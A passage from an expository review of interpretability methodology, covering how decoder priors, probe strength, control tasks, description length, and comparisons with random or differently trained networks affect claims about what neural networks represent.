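Olah and colleagues warn that learned priors give the most photorealistic images but can leave it unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. Later work with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, supports this warning. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that the choice of diffusion prior changed the quality of the explanations, and it recommends interpreting each explanation relative to its prior. For one feature, it also compares 2,000 images generated with guidance from the feature against a baseline of images that the same model generated without guidance. Stronger guidance moved the images further from the baseline. This distance shows that the feature affects the output, but not that the change corresponds to any concept a person would recognise.

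Another option is to use a prior that contains nothing about the concept. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, produced recognisable volcanoes and city streets from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, without any trained generator. They built each image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels and adjusted all the layers at once, with small random shifts and added noise. When they optimised the pixels directly, they got the familiar meaningless patterns. The sum of layers favours the smooth structure of natural images but contains no volcanoes, so the volcanoes must have come from CLIP. Fort and Whitaker also steered some of the images with phrases such as "volumetric lighting", so the polish of those images may not come from the concept alone.

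An experimenter can also give the same features to several decoders, as *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) does with direct pixel optimisation, an untrained generator and a pretrained diffusion model. A detail that appears with all three is less likely to come from any one decoder's prior.

### Drawing many pictures from the same features

Bordes and colleagues accept that the decoder has a strong prior and look at how much its images vary. Their representation-conditioned diffusion model (RCDM) learns to remove noise from photographs given each photograph's features, typically 2,048 numbers from a ResNet-50 classifier or a similar network trained without labels. After training, it can generate any number of images from one set of features, each starting from different noise. The researchers interpret whatever stays the same across these images as information in the features, and whatever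 varies widely as information the network has lost.

The animal's pose and size stayed much the same from one image to the next with networks trained without labels, while the background varied freely with a network trained on class labels. To check that the images fitted the features, Bordes and colleagues ran each image back through the network and ranked validation photographs by how close their features were to the image's. The original photograph had an average rank of 1.00 for Dino, one of the networks trained without labels, and 5.65 for the network trained with labels.

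They also trained an RCDM on features from a ResNet-50 with random weights and showed its pictures for a photograph of the Earth next to those for trained networks. Their table of ranks covers only trained networks, so the random network has no score. A network they stopped after one pass through its training images is more informative. Its features carried mostly colour and texture, and the RCDM drew vehicles in similar colours from the features of a parrot. None of the vehicle parts in those pictures came from the parrot. After five passes, the shapes were better defined.

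The prior can hold a detail constant across samples even if the detail isn't in the features. Suppose an RCDM draws 20 brown horses from the features of one brown horse. If the features indicate only "horse" and 95 percent of the horses in its training photographs are brown, all 20 will be brown with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36 percent. If half of them are brown, the probability is about one in a million. Every horse would have a head in either case, so drawing a head every time is no evidence that the features contain one. Constancy is even less informative if the generator produces less variety than its training photographs contain.

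A better test is to change the photograph and see whether the detail changes too. Bordes and colleagues enlarged a photograph, shifted it and removed its colour, then generated new images from the altered versions. The new images reflected the changes in scale and colour but not the vertical shifts. The generator stayed the same, as in the VisCoIN test, so its prior can't explain why the images changed with the photograph.

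Poor drawings can also mislead, because a decoder may fail to draw information that the features contain. An RCDM trained on ordinary photographs had difficulty redrawing colour-coded maps of street scenes from Dino's features. Bordes and colleagues trained another RCDM on such maps, with the same frozen network, and it reproduced them almost exactly.

### How much a good drawing should count

Kamitani and Shirakawa put these comparisons into one number, the likelihood ratio. If $T$ is the claim and $C$ the observation that the output is convincing, then

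$$\Lambda = \frac{P(C \mid T)}{P(C \mid \text{not } T)}.$$

The observation multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$. If a good drawing appears with probability 0.9 whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1, and someone who thought the claim 50 percent likely should still think so. If the probability is only 0.01 when the claim is false, the ratio is 90, and the same person should now think the claim about 99 percent likely. The forensic artist's drawings succeeded 60 percent of the time with the real witness, so one success has a ratio of only 1.3 if the success rate with the stand-in is 45 percent, and 6 if it is 10 percent.

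Choosing the best of several drawings lowers the ratio quickly. With a 2 percent chance of a false success, one convincing drawing has a ratio of 0.9/0.02, or 45. If the drawing is the best of 20 and the numerator stays at 0.9, the ratio is 2.7. The ratios from several drawings don't simply multiply, because drawings from the same decoder share its prior and tend to succeed or fail together.

The denominator also depends on which alternative is true and how the test is built. Suppose the claim is that the network has learned what heads are, and judges either rate a drawing's realism or try to match it to the right photograph among 100. Plausible probabilities of success might be:

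| Test | Claim true | Prior alone | Class guess and prior | Features that copy the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head looks real | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Match among 100 mammals, 20 per class | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Match among 100 horses | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

How realistic the images look can't distinguish the claim from any of the alternatives. Matching among mixed mammals gives a ratio of 90 against the prior alone but only 18 against a class guess, because the class narrows the choice to 20 photographs. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore recommend drawing the wrong options from the same category as the right one. Even then, the ratio against features that copy the input is 1, however many horses the judges choose from. To lower that ratio's denominator, the experimenter has to change the decoder so that it can't find the head in a copied photograph by itself.

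## Choosing how strong the decoder may be

Making a decoder weaker is the obvious way to stop it from finding heads by itself, but a weak decoder can also miss information that the features contain. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran into both problems when reading the answers to simple word tasks from the activations of six language models. The weakest decoder was the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to its earlier activations and needs no training. When the task was to name a word's first letter, the lens ranked the right answer in its top ten only 8 percent of the time in one version of Google's Gemma 2. A trained probe with a hidden layer did so 91 percent of the time, which shows that the activations contained information the lens missed.

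The same kind of probe scored 82 to 88 percent at naming an object's usual colour across the six models, but these scores are no evidence that the activations encoded colour. When Nadaf trained the probe on shuffled answers, it scored 88 to 99 percent. There are few common colour words, so a probe can usually get the right one into its top ten by listing the most frequent colours every time. A researcher using only the logit lens would have missed the letters, but the stronger probe's raw scores would have led them to report colours that the probe may never have read from the activations.

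### Control tasks

Nadaf's shuffled answers are a version of the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a list of features that depends on the rest of the sentence. The real task was to predict a word's part of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, from its features. They built and used the control task as follows:

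1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags coming up more often, as in real text.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. If "ran" draws "adjective", every "ran" counts as an adjective.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the same features to predict the random tags, and test it on other sentences.
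4. Subtract its accuracy on the random tags from the accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

No rule of English connects a word to its random tag, so the probe has to recognise each word from its features and memorise the tag. The memorised tags also work on the test sentences, because most of their words appear in the training sentences. The probe can only guess the tags of the remaining words.

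| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with 40 percent dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 on the control task. The larger probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence that ELMo's features represent parts of speech. The probes also made different mistakes. The larger one often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while the linear probe made that mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe found separate signs of "plural" and "name" in the features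 and combined them itself.

They tried several ways of restricting the probes. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Training on fewer sentences also helped, since learning parts of speech takes fewer examples than memorising a random list. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped too when set to the right strength. Dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular restriction at the time, but it didn't make these probes more selective. This is probably because dropout discourages a probe from fitting accidents of its training sentences, whereas a memorised word list works just as well on new sentences.

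These restrictions don't necessarily work for other tasks. When probes had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, training them on fewer sentences reduced their accuracy considerably. The most accurate probes for this task also had hidden layers, even after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity, which suggests that the simplest probe missed some of the grammar in the features.

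Selectivity can also change how features compare. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was lower on the first layer, at 26.0 against 31.4. The first layer is closer to the words themselves, so the probe may have scored 0.6 points higher there by recognising words and memorising their usual tags.

### When the features make the random task easy

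Selectivity measures the decoder fairly only if the control score depends on the decoder alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that it doesn't. They trained a prefix, a series of 200 vectors placed before the sentence, that led the language model GPT-2 to output the part of speech itself, without a separate probe. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, and also ran all three on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

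| Method | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity | Part of speech, random weights (%) | Control task, random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden units | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

When the three were tested with random weights, the prefix learned the least on its own, which makes it the most dependable by that test. It scored only 13.14 percent on the real task, barely above the 12.58 percent that comes from always guessing the most common tag. But it also has the lowest selectivity, which would make it the least dependable.

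The last column explains much of the contradiction. The same methods' control scores fell by 13 to 67 points when the weights were random. To solve the random task, a decoder has to identify the word, and GPT-2's trained features make that easy. A high control score can therefore reflect features that identify words well rather than a decoder that is too strong.

The test with random weights isn't neutral either, because the prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, and randomising them damages the decoder along with the features. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the noise in a random network stops the prefix from learning the task.

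The real and random tasks can also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the decoder. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity for two grammatical measures, the length and depth of dependencies, throughout the training of two language models. The random answers were easier to decode because they depend only on the word, while the true answers depend mostly on the sentence. Negative selectivity does not prove that the features lack the information. Selectivity is most useful for comparing decoders on the same features and the same real task, and less useful for comparing networks or concepts.

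### Measuring the effort instead

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how large the probe had to be or how much training it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as the length of a message. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the features, but only the sender has the labels. The more regular the relation between features and labels, the fewer bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

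In their online code, the sender transmits the first block of labels without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, at a cost of $-\log_2 p$ bits for a label to which the probe gave probability $p$. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. With $t_1$ labels in the first block and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probe after block $i$ of $S$, the total is

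$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block } i+1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j).$$

Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no labels are sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits. If the real task is easy to learn, the probe might give the correct labels a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, for a total of $100 + 61 + 37 = 198$ bits. On a random task that takes longer to memorise, the probe might give them 0.6 and then 0.95, for a total of $100 + 295 + 37 = 432$ bits. The probes do equally well on the last block, but the message for the random task is more than twice as long.

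Voita and Titov found a case like this in ELMo's lowest layer, where a word's features don't yet depend on the rest of the sentence. Their probe scored 93.7 percent on parts of speech and 96.3 percent on random tags, so accuracy made the random task look easier. The description length, measured with the online code, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

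They also used a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units the probe doesn't need. The probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones. The online code doesn't describe the weights, but part of its length still reflects the size of the probe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the length of an online code minus the code length under the final model is an upper bound on a description length for that model's parameters. The online code is easier to use than the variational code because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

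Description length still depends on the experimenter's choices. The variational code needs a prior over weights. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) points out that an experimenter can choose this prior to favour certain probes. The online code depends on the training procedure and on how the data are split into blocks. Description length also doesn't solve the problem Li and colleagues raised. With the same probe design, the online code for the random tags grew from 302 kilobits in ELMo's lowest layer to 717 in its highest, presumably because words become harder to recognise.

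For drawings, a simple substitute is to train the decoder on growing shares of the pictures (1, 2, 5, 10 percent and so on) and record its error on the next batch each time. A decoder that only memorises will improve slowly, if at all, on pictures it hasn't trained on.

### The case against simple probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes altogether. If the goal is to estimate how much information the features $R$ contain about a property $T$, then any probe $q$ gives a lower bound,

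$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about $T$ without the features and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average logarithmic penalty. A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, so one should use the best probe available. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and features that encode the answer, and the question posed by Hewitt and Liang is a false dichotomy.

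The argument's proponents acknowledge a problem with it. BERT, a widely used language model, almost certainly gives every sentence different features, so its features contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure the information in the sentence and reveal nothing about BERT. To address this, the proponents compare the features with a control function, which keeps only the identity of the word. For parts of speech, the estimated information was higher for BERT than for this control in only five of eleven languages.

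In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) reply that the dichotomy is valid. They show that control tasks and control functions lead to the same errors, apart from irrelevant terms, and that in practice the two criteria mostly lead to the same choice of probe.

*Pareto Probing* shows that optimising for simplicity alone also fails. If only the simplest probes count, the best features for predicting a word's part of speech are a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which word it is. These features involve no learning, but they encode the word's identity, which is the strongest clue to its part of speech. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity and comparing the whole curves.

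The complexity a decoder needs can show whether a network has learned something. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained maps that match a language model's activations to the steps of a simple algorithm, then checked the match by swapping activations between inputs. Their strongest map matched almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model had learned anything, so its score was useless as evidence of learning. Smaller maps came to match perfectly as training went on, so the size of the smallest map that worked did reflect learning.

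In many studies, the decoder's strength has little effect on the conclusions. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, mentions several studies in which complex probes scored higher but showed similar relative trends. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes raised accuracy without changing its conclusions. But an experimenter can't know in advance whether this will hold in a new case.

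### Control tasks for pictures

For drawn heads, a control task randomly pairs each training photograph with the head picture from another photograph and keeps the pairing fixed throughout training. The experimenter trains a new decoder of the original design on the same frozen features. Since lower MSE is better, selectivity is the control MSE minus the real MSE.

Words recur in new sentences, but the training photographs don't recur in the test set, and nothing in a new photograph indicates which head it would have been assigned. As with Nadaf's shuffled colours, the control's score on new photographs therefore shows only how well a decoder does by falling back on typical heads. To measure memorisation, the experimenter can test both decoders on slightly altered copies of the training photographs, made brighter or with added noise, and report the real decoder's score on new photographs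 separately.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) used a control of this kind for models that answer questions about images. It gave each multiple-choice question a fixed random answer and measured selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real answers and on the random ones. At one position in the models' processing, selectivity was above 25 points for all five models, and at another it was below 10. However, if no question appeared in both training and testing, even a very large probe would score close to chance on the random answers. The comparison would then show that the probe had found real information, but not how much it could memorise.

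It also matters which photographs exchange heads. In the earlier single-pixel example, the MSE was 1,200 for a decoder with no information and 400 for one given only the class. A decoder that memorises nothing can't get below 1,200 if photographs exchange heads across all classes, but it can infer the class and reach 400 if horses exchange heads only with horses. Pairing within classes is therefore better, because the real and control decoders can then both use the class, and selectivity measures what the real decoder gains beyond it.

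Suppose a small decoder has an MSE of 150 on the real heads and 390 on the exchanged ones, while a large decoder has 120 and 140. The large decoder draws better, but its selectivity is 20, compared with 240 for the small decoder, so its good drawings could come from memory.

A control task detects only whether the decoder is memorising, so selectivity can be high even if the features merely copy the photograph and the decoder finds the head in it.

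### Controlling for position

A control task can also keep a suspected shortcut and randomise everything else. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used this kind of control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, where the suspected shortcut was a word's position in a model's written reasoning. They took the activations at each position and inserted them, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe had to predict which insertions would produce the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so the probe could have scored well just by detecting position.

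They trained two control probes. For the origin control, they gave every activation at a given position the same random label, so the probe could succeed only by identifying the position. For the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any link between the labels and individual questions.

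They scored the probes by the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over 25 tasks, the results were:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the activations carry some information about their position. But the success rates of the positions gave a score only about 0.05 above chance, so most of the real probe's score must come from something else. The averages hide a failure on questions about causal judgement, where the probe for Qwen scored 0.524, hardly better than its controls.

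*Refit the Probe* (2026) controls for position by swapping whole label sequences between inputs, which preserves the typical label at each position. Its control probes were only as accurate as predictions from position alone, while most of the real probes were almost perfect.

Photographs have a similar shortcut, because animals' heads tend to appear in the upper part of the frame. To control for this, the experimenter can restrict exchanges of head pictures to photographs whose heads occupy the same region. A decoder that has learned only where heads usually are will then do equally well on the real and the exchanged pictures.

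### Using several decoder sizes

It is safer to repeat the experiment with several decoder sizes, since no single size is right for every concept and network. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. They measured how much of a layer's input a decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output, and compared trained layers with the same layers given random weights. Their score, $R^2$, is the share of the input's variance that the decoder recovers, so 1 is perfect.

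The comparison covered four layers in each of five networks. The smallest decoder was linear. The larger ones started from the linear solution and added a hidden layer 1, 4 or 16 times as wide as the layer's output. Switching from the linear decoder to the widest one kept the sign of the difference between trained and random weights the same in 18 of 20 cases. The size of the difference changed by a median of 0.010 and at most 0.061.

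These results support comparing networks with a simple decoder, but only when the difference between the networks is large enough. In AlexNet, the trained layers scored 0.103 lower on average than the random ones, much more than scores typically change with a different decoder. In ResNet-50, the average difference was only 0.003, and Spiridonov and colleagues treat effects below about 0.01 as too small to distinguish from the effect of the choice of decoder.

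The scores themselves were less stable than the comparisons. Widening the decoder from 4 to 16 times changed the score by less than 0.01 in only 63 percent of cases, short of the 80 percent required before the study. On shuffled targets, $R^2$ was below 0.1 in only 58 percent of cases, when at least 90 percent had been required. Where a layer compresses its input, larger decoders kept recovering more, so a score from any one decoder is only a lower bound.

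For Wang and Zhu's contrast, the experimenter would freeze the networks trained with and without concept supervision, then train new decoders on each, from a linear map to a large convolutional decoder. The experimenter would also run a control task with exchanged heads for every decoder size. The sizes should be chosen in advance and the results reported for all of them, because reporting only the most favourable size is another way of picking the best of many outputs.

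If the supervised network gives better drawings at every decoder size while the control scores stay poor, the result doesn't depend on one choice of decoder. If its advantage is large with small decoders and disappears with large ones, both networks probably had the information about heads, and concept supervision made it easier to extract. If the advantage appears only with the largest decoders, just as they begin to reproduce the exchanged heads, it may be due to memorisation. Wang and Zhu's single comparison is compatible with all three patterns.

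## Comparing with untrained and differently trained networks

A control task can't show whether training the network made any difference, because even an untrained network may pass on enough information about the photograph for the decoder to find the head. To test this, the experimenter keeps the decoder's design and training pictures the same and changes the network that supplies the features.

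Each network needs its own newly trained decoder. Feature 57 might respond to a vertical edge in one network and to a patch of brown in another, so a decoder fitted to one would fail on the other even if both networks contained the same information. Each decoder also needs settings that suit its features. Untrained features may have much larger or smaller values than trained ones, so a learning rate that works well for one can work poorly for the other.

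### Choosing the comparison network

Comparison networks differ in how much they have in common with the network under study.

| Comparison network | What it has in common with the network under study | What could explain a better score for the network under study |
|---|---|---|
| New random weights | Architecture and input | Training of any kind |
| Random weights with the trained weights' mean and variance | Also the typical size of the weights | The arrangement of the weights, not their size |
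| Trained embeddings, other weights random | Also the learned vector for each word | Training of the later layers |
| Early checkpoint | Also the start of training | The rest of training |
| Trained on another task, or on shuffled labels | Architecture and some practice at learning | The particular task |
| Trained on class labels only | Architecture, photographs and classes | Concept-level supervision |

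A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, called an embedding, before its first layer. Image classifiers don't have these embeddings, but an experimenter can do something similar by keeping the first trained layers and randomising the rest.

A random network is the easiest comparison because it needs no training. But beating it is weak evidence for concept supervision, since any training on photographs might give the same advantage. Wang and Zhu's claim requires a comparison with a network trained only on class labels, which is the one they chose.

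### Saliency maps that survive randomisation

Random networks became a well-known control through work on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's answer. The simplest map shows the gradient, which is how much a class's score changes when each pixel changes slightly. People had often judged these maps by whether they highlighted the object in the photograph.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the classifier had learned. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 classifier with random ones in 17 steps, from the output down to the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. They also randomised one layer at a time. In a separate test, they trained small networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels.

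The gradient maps changed substantially, as did those from GradCAM, a method that uses the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. With integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps, but the maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for or against the class.

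Adebayo and colleagues explain the outlines with a network that has a single 3 by 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel are active. In a uniform region the same positions are active everywhere, so the map is flat, but at an edge the pattern changes and a line appears. This happens with random weights too. An edge detector, which involves no network, produces maps that look very similar to those from Guided Backpropagation.

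### How randomisation tests can mislead

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later found faults in the randomisation tests. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* compared them with a test that blurs the regions a map marks as important and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. Guided Backpropagation did poorly in the randomisation tests but clearly beat the plain gradient in the blurring test.

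One reason is that the randomisation test rewards noise. It counts a low SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation as a success, and two unrelated noise patterns have a low SSIM whatever the network has learned. When the covariance is zero, the second factor in the SSIM formula becomes

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}.$$

With a variance of 1,000 in each map and $C_2 = 58.5$, this is 0.03. A noisy method can therefore pass easily, and gradients in this kind of network are noisy.

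Binder and colleagues also show that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations past the random weights, and the class scores before and after randomising one layer remained clearly correlated. A map that stays the same may therefore be correct, because the network's behaviour has barely changed.

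The problem with noise doesn't affect drawings of heads, because the experimenter compares each drawing with a target picture, which noise wouldn't match. Partial randomisation is still a problem, because if someone randomised TCNL's head extractor but kept the trained shallow extractor, the features could still contain what the shallow extractor had learned.

The choice of photographs also matters, because an ordinary photograph often has one prominent object that maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps of the trained networks differed visibly from those of a random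 network. A network trained on the other task was a more informative comparison here than a random one, because the experimenters knew in advance where the two maps should differ.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activation as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large learned collection. Researchers hope each direction, or latent, corresponds to one concept. To check many latents at once, they have a language model read passages in which a latent is active and write an explanation of what it responds to. The language model then uses the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on marked words in other passages. A score of 0.5 on these judgments is chance, and 1 is perfect.

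Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the autoencoders on 100 million tokens, with 32 latents active at a time, and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. They compared five variants of each model. In the largest model, the results were as follows:

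| Variant | Explanation score | Entropy over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Well above chance | Rises in later layers |
| Model before its first training step | Similar to the trained model | Low |
| All weights re-randomised, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Similar | Low |
| The same, but with trained embeddings | Similar | Low |
| Trained model given fresh noise instead of each token's embedding | Near chance | High throughout |

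The noise control shows that the scoring procedure can give a low score. It still uses the trained model, but the same word gets a different random vector each time it appears, so nothing in the activations corresponds consistently to the text. In the random models, the activations still correspond consistently to the text, which was apparently enough for a good score.

Scores for the smallest models separated trained from random weights to some extent, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. On several other measures, including activation size, the re-randomised models were closer to the trained model than the freshly initialised model was. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because re-randomising preserved the size of the weights, which is a practical reason to include a control whose random weights match the trained ones in size.

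Entropy here measures how widely a latent's activation is spread over tokens. A latent that responds only to the token "horse" has zero entropy, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. At every layer, latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Latents from the trained model became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

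High entropy alone doesn't show abstraction, because the noise control also had high entropy. We can distinguish the trained model from all the controls only by using both measures, since its later latents have good explanation scores and also respond to many tokens. Heap and colleagues call their entropy analysis preliminary, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

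In defence of the autoencoders, one can say that they correctly described the random models. Suppose that each input $x$ is a mixture of a few active concepts out of many, so that $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ lists the concepts' strengths, $D$ holds a direction for each concept and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. A layer of random weights $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

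The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are still active. An autoencoder that finds them has found real structure, though it comes from the text rather than the model's training. In experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activations look sparser than their inputs.

The same control can separate trained from random models when the method is different. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the individual dimensions of a language model without training an autoencoder. None of the 175 candidates reached the required score of 0.75 in randomly initialised versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in the random version of Mistral 7B. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for random models and 0.76 to 0.84 for trained ones. The random models still scored above chance (0.5) because similarities between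 word embeddings survive random layers. Each model had only one random version, so these results can't show how much the scores vary between sets of random weights.

Randomising the autoencoder instead of the model tests whether the autoencoder's learned directions matter. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders with frozen random parts came within 3 to 8 percent of fully trained ones when a probe could use five latents to detect a concept. The trained model was the same in both cases, so the learned directions added little to what a probe could get from random ones.

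### A formal test against many random networks

A single random network may score unusually high or low by chance, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing the trained network with many random ones. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent responses in parts of its brain because it tested many locations without correcting for chance successes.

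The test has four steps:

1. Choose a family of null networks, which lack the learned computation in question but are otherwise similar to the trained network.
2. Choose a statistic $T$, such as a probe's accuracy on new examples.
3. Run the complete analysis on the trained network to get $T_{\text{obs}}$, and on $B$ null networks to get $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
4. Calculate the p-value, which estimates how often a null network would do at least as well:

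$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 100 null networks matches the trained one, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If four match it, the p-value is 5/101, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Twenty null networks are the practical minimum for getting below that limit, because the smallest possible p-value with 20 is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies the test to three probing experiments, each with 100 null networks. In the first experiment, a linear probe used BERT's features, averaged over the text, to predict whether a film review was positive. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from the random networks at any layer. This is probably because random layers still give "wonderful" and "dreadful" different features, so a probe can learn which words appear in positive reviews.

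For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. Much of the information was already in the embeddings of individual words, and random layers passed it on. Comparing BERT only with guessing would have made all of this information seem to come from its later layers.

The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. The null networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but by the end of the model the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation among the null networks. Random networks vary so little on this task that even a small gain is highly significant, so papers should report the size of the gain along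 with the p-value.

The choice of null network has to fit the claim. For example, the paper also lists random rotations of the features. A rotation mixes the features, so it can test a claim that one particular neuron responds to heads, but it can't test whether information about heads is present, because it preserves everything that an unrestricted linear probe can read.

The test is also not enough to support a general claim about a training method, because comparing a hundred random networks with one trained network doesn't measure how much trained networks vary. To claim that concept supervision generally improves drawings, Wang and Zhu would need to compare several networks trained with it to several trained without it.

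### Null networks trained on other problems

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, used both untrained and differently trained networks as nulls. They studied physics-informed neural networks, which take a position $x$ and a time $t$ and output the solution $u$ of an equation, such as the temperature at that point. Training penalises the network for failing to satisfy the equation. One example is the Burgers equation, in which a wave can steepen into a shock:

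$$u_t + u\,u_x = \nu\,u_{xx}.$$

The subscripts are derivatives. The term $u\,u_x$ describes how the wave carries itself along (advection), and $\nu\,u_{xx}$ describes how it spreads out (diffusion).

One study tested whether a network's hidden layers represent the separate terms of its equation. It calculated the terms from exact or independently computed solutions, so a probe couldn't succeed by reading back the network's output. For each equation, the null networks were five untrained networks and 15 or 18 networks trained on other equations. A trained network passed on a measure only if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of the null networks' scores. With 23 null networks, this threshold is close to the second-highest score.

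Shuffled answers, as used in a control task, would have been far too easy a baseline to beat. Neighbouring points have similar values of $u$ and similar features in almost any network, trained or not. Shuffling the values across points destroys this smoothness, so a probe can no longer predict them. For every concept in the study, the probe did better on the real values than on the shuffled ones by more than five standard deviations, including for concepts it could predict equally well from untrained networks.

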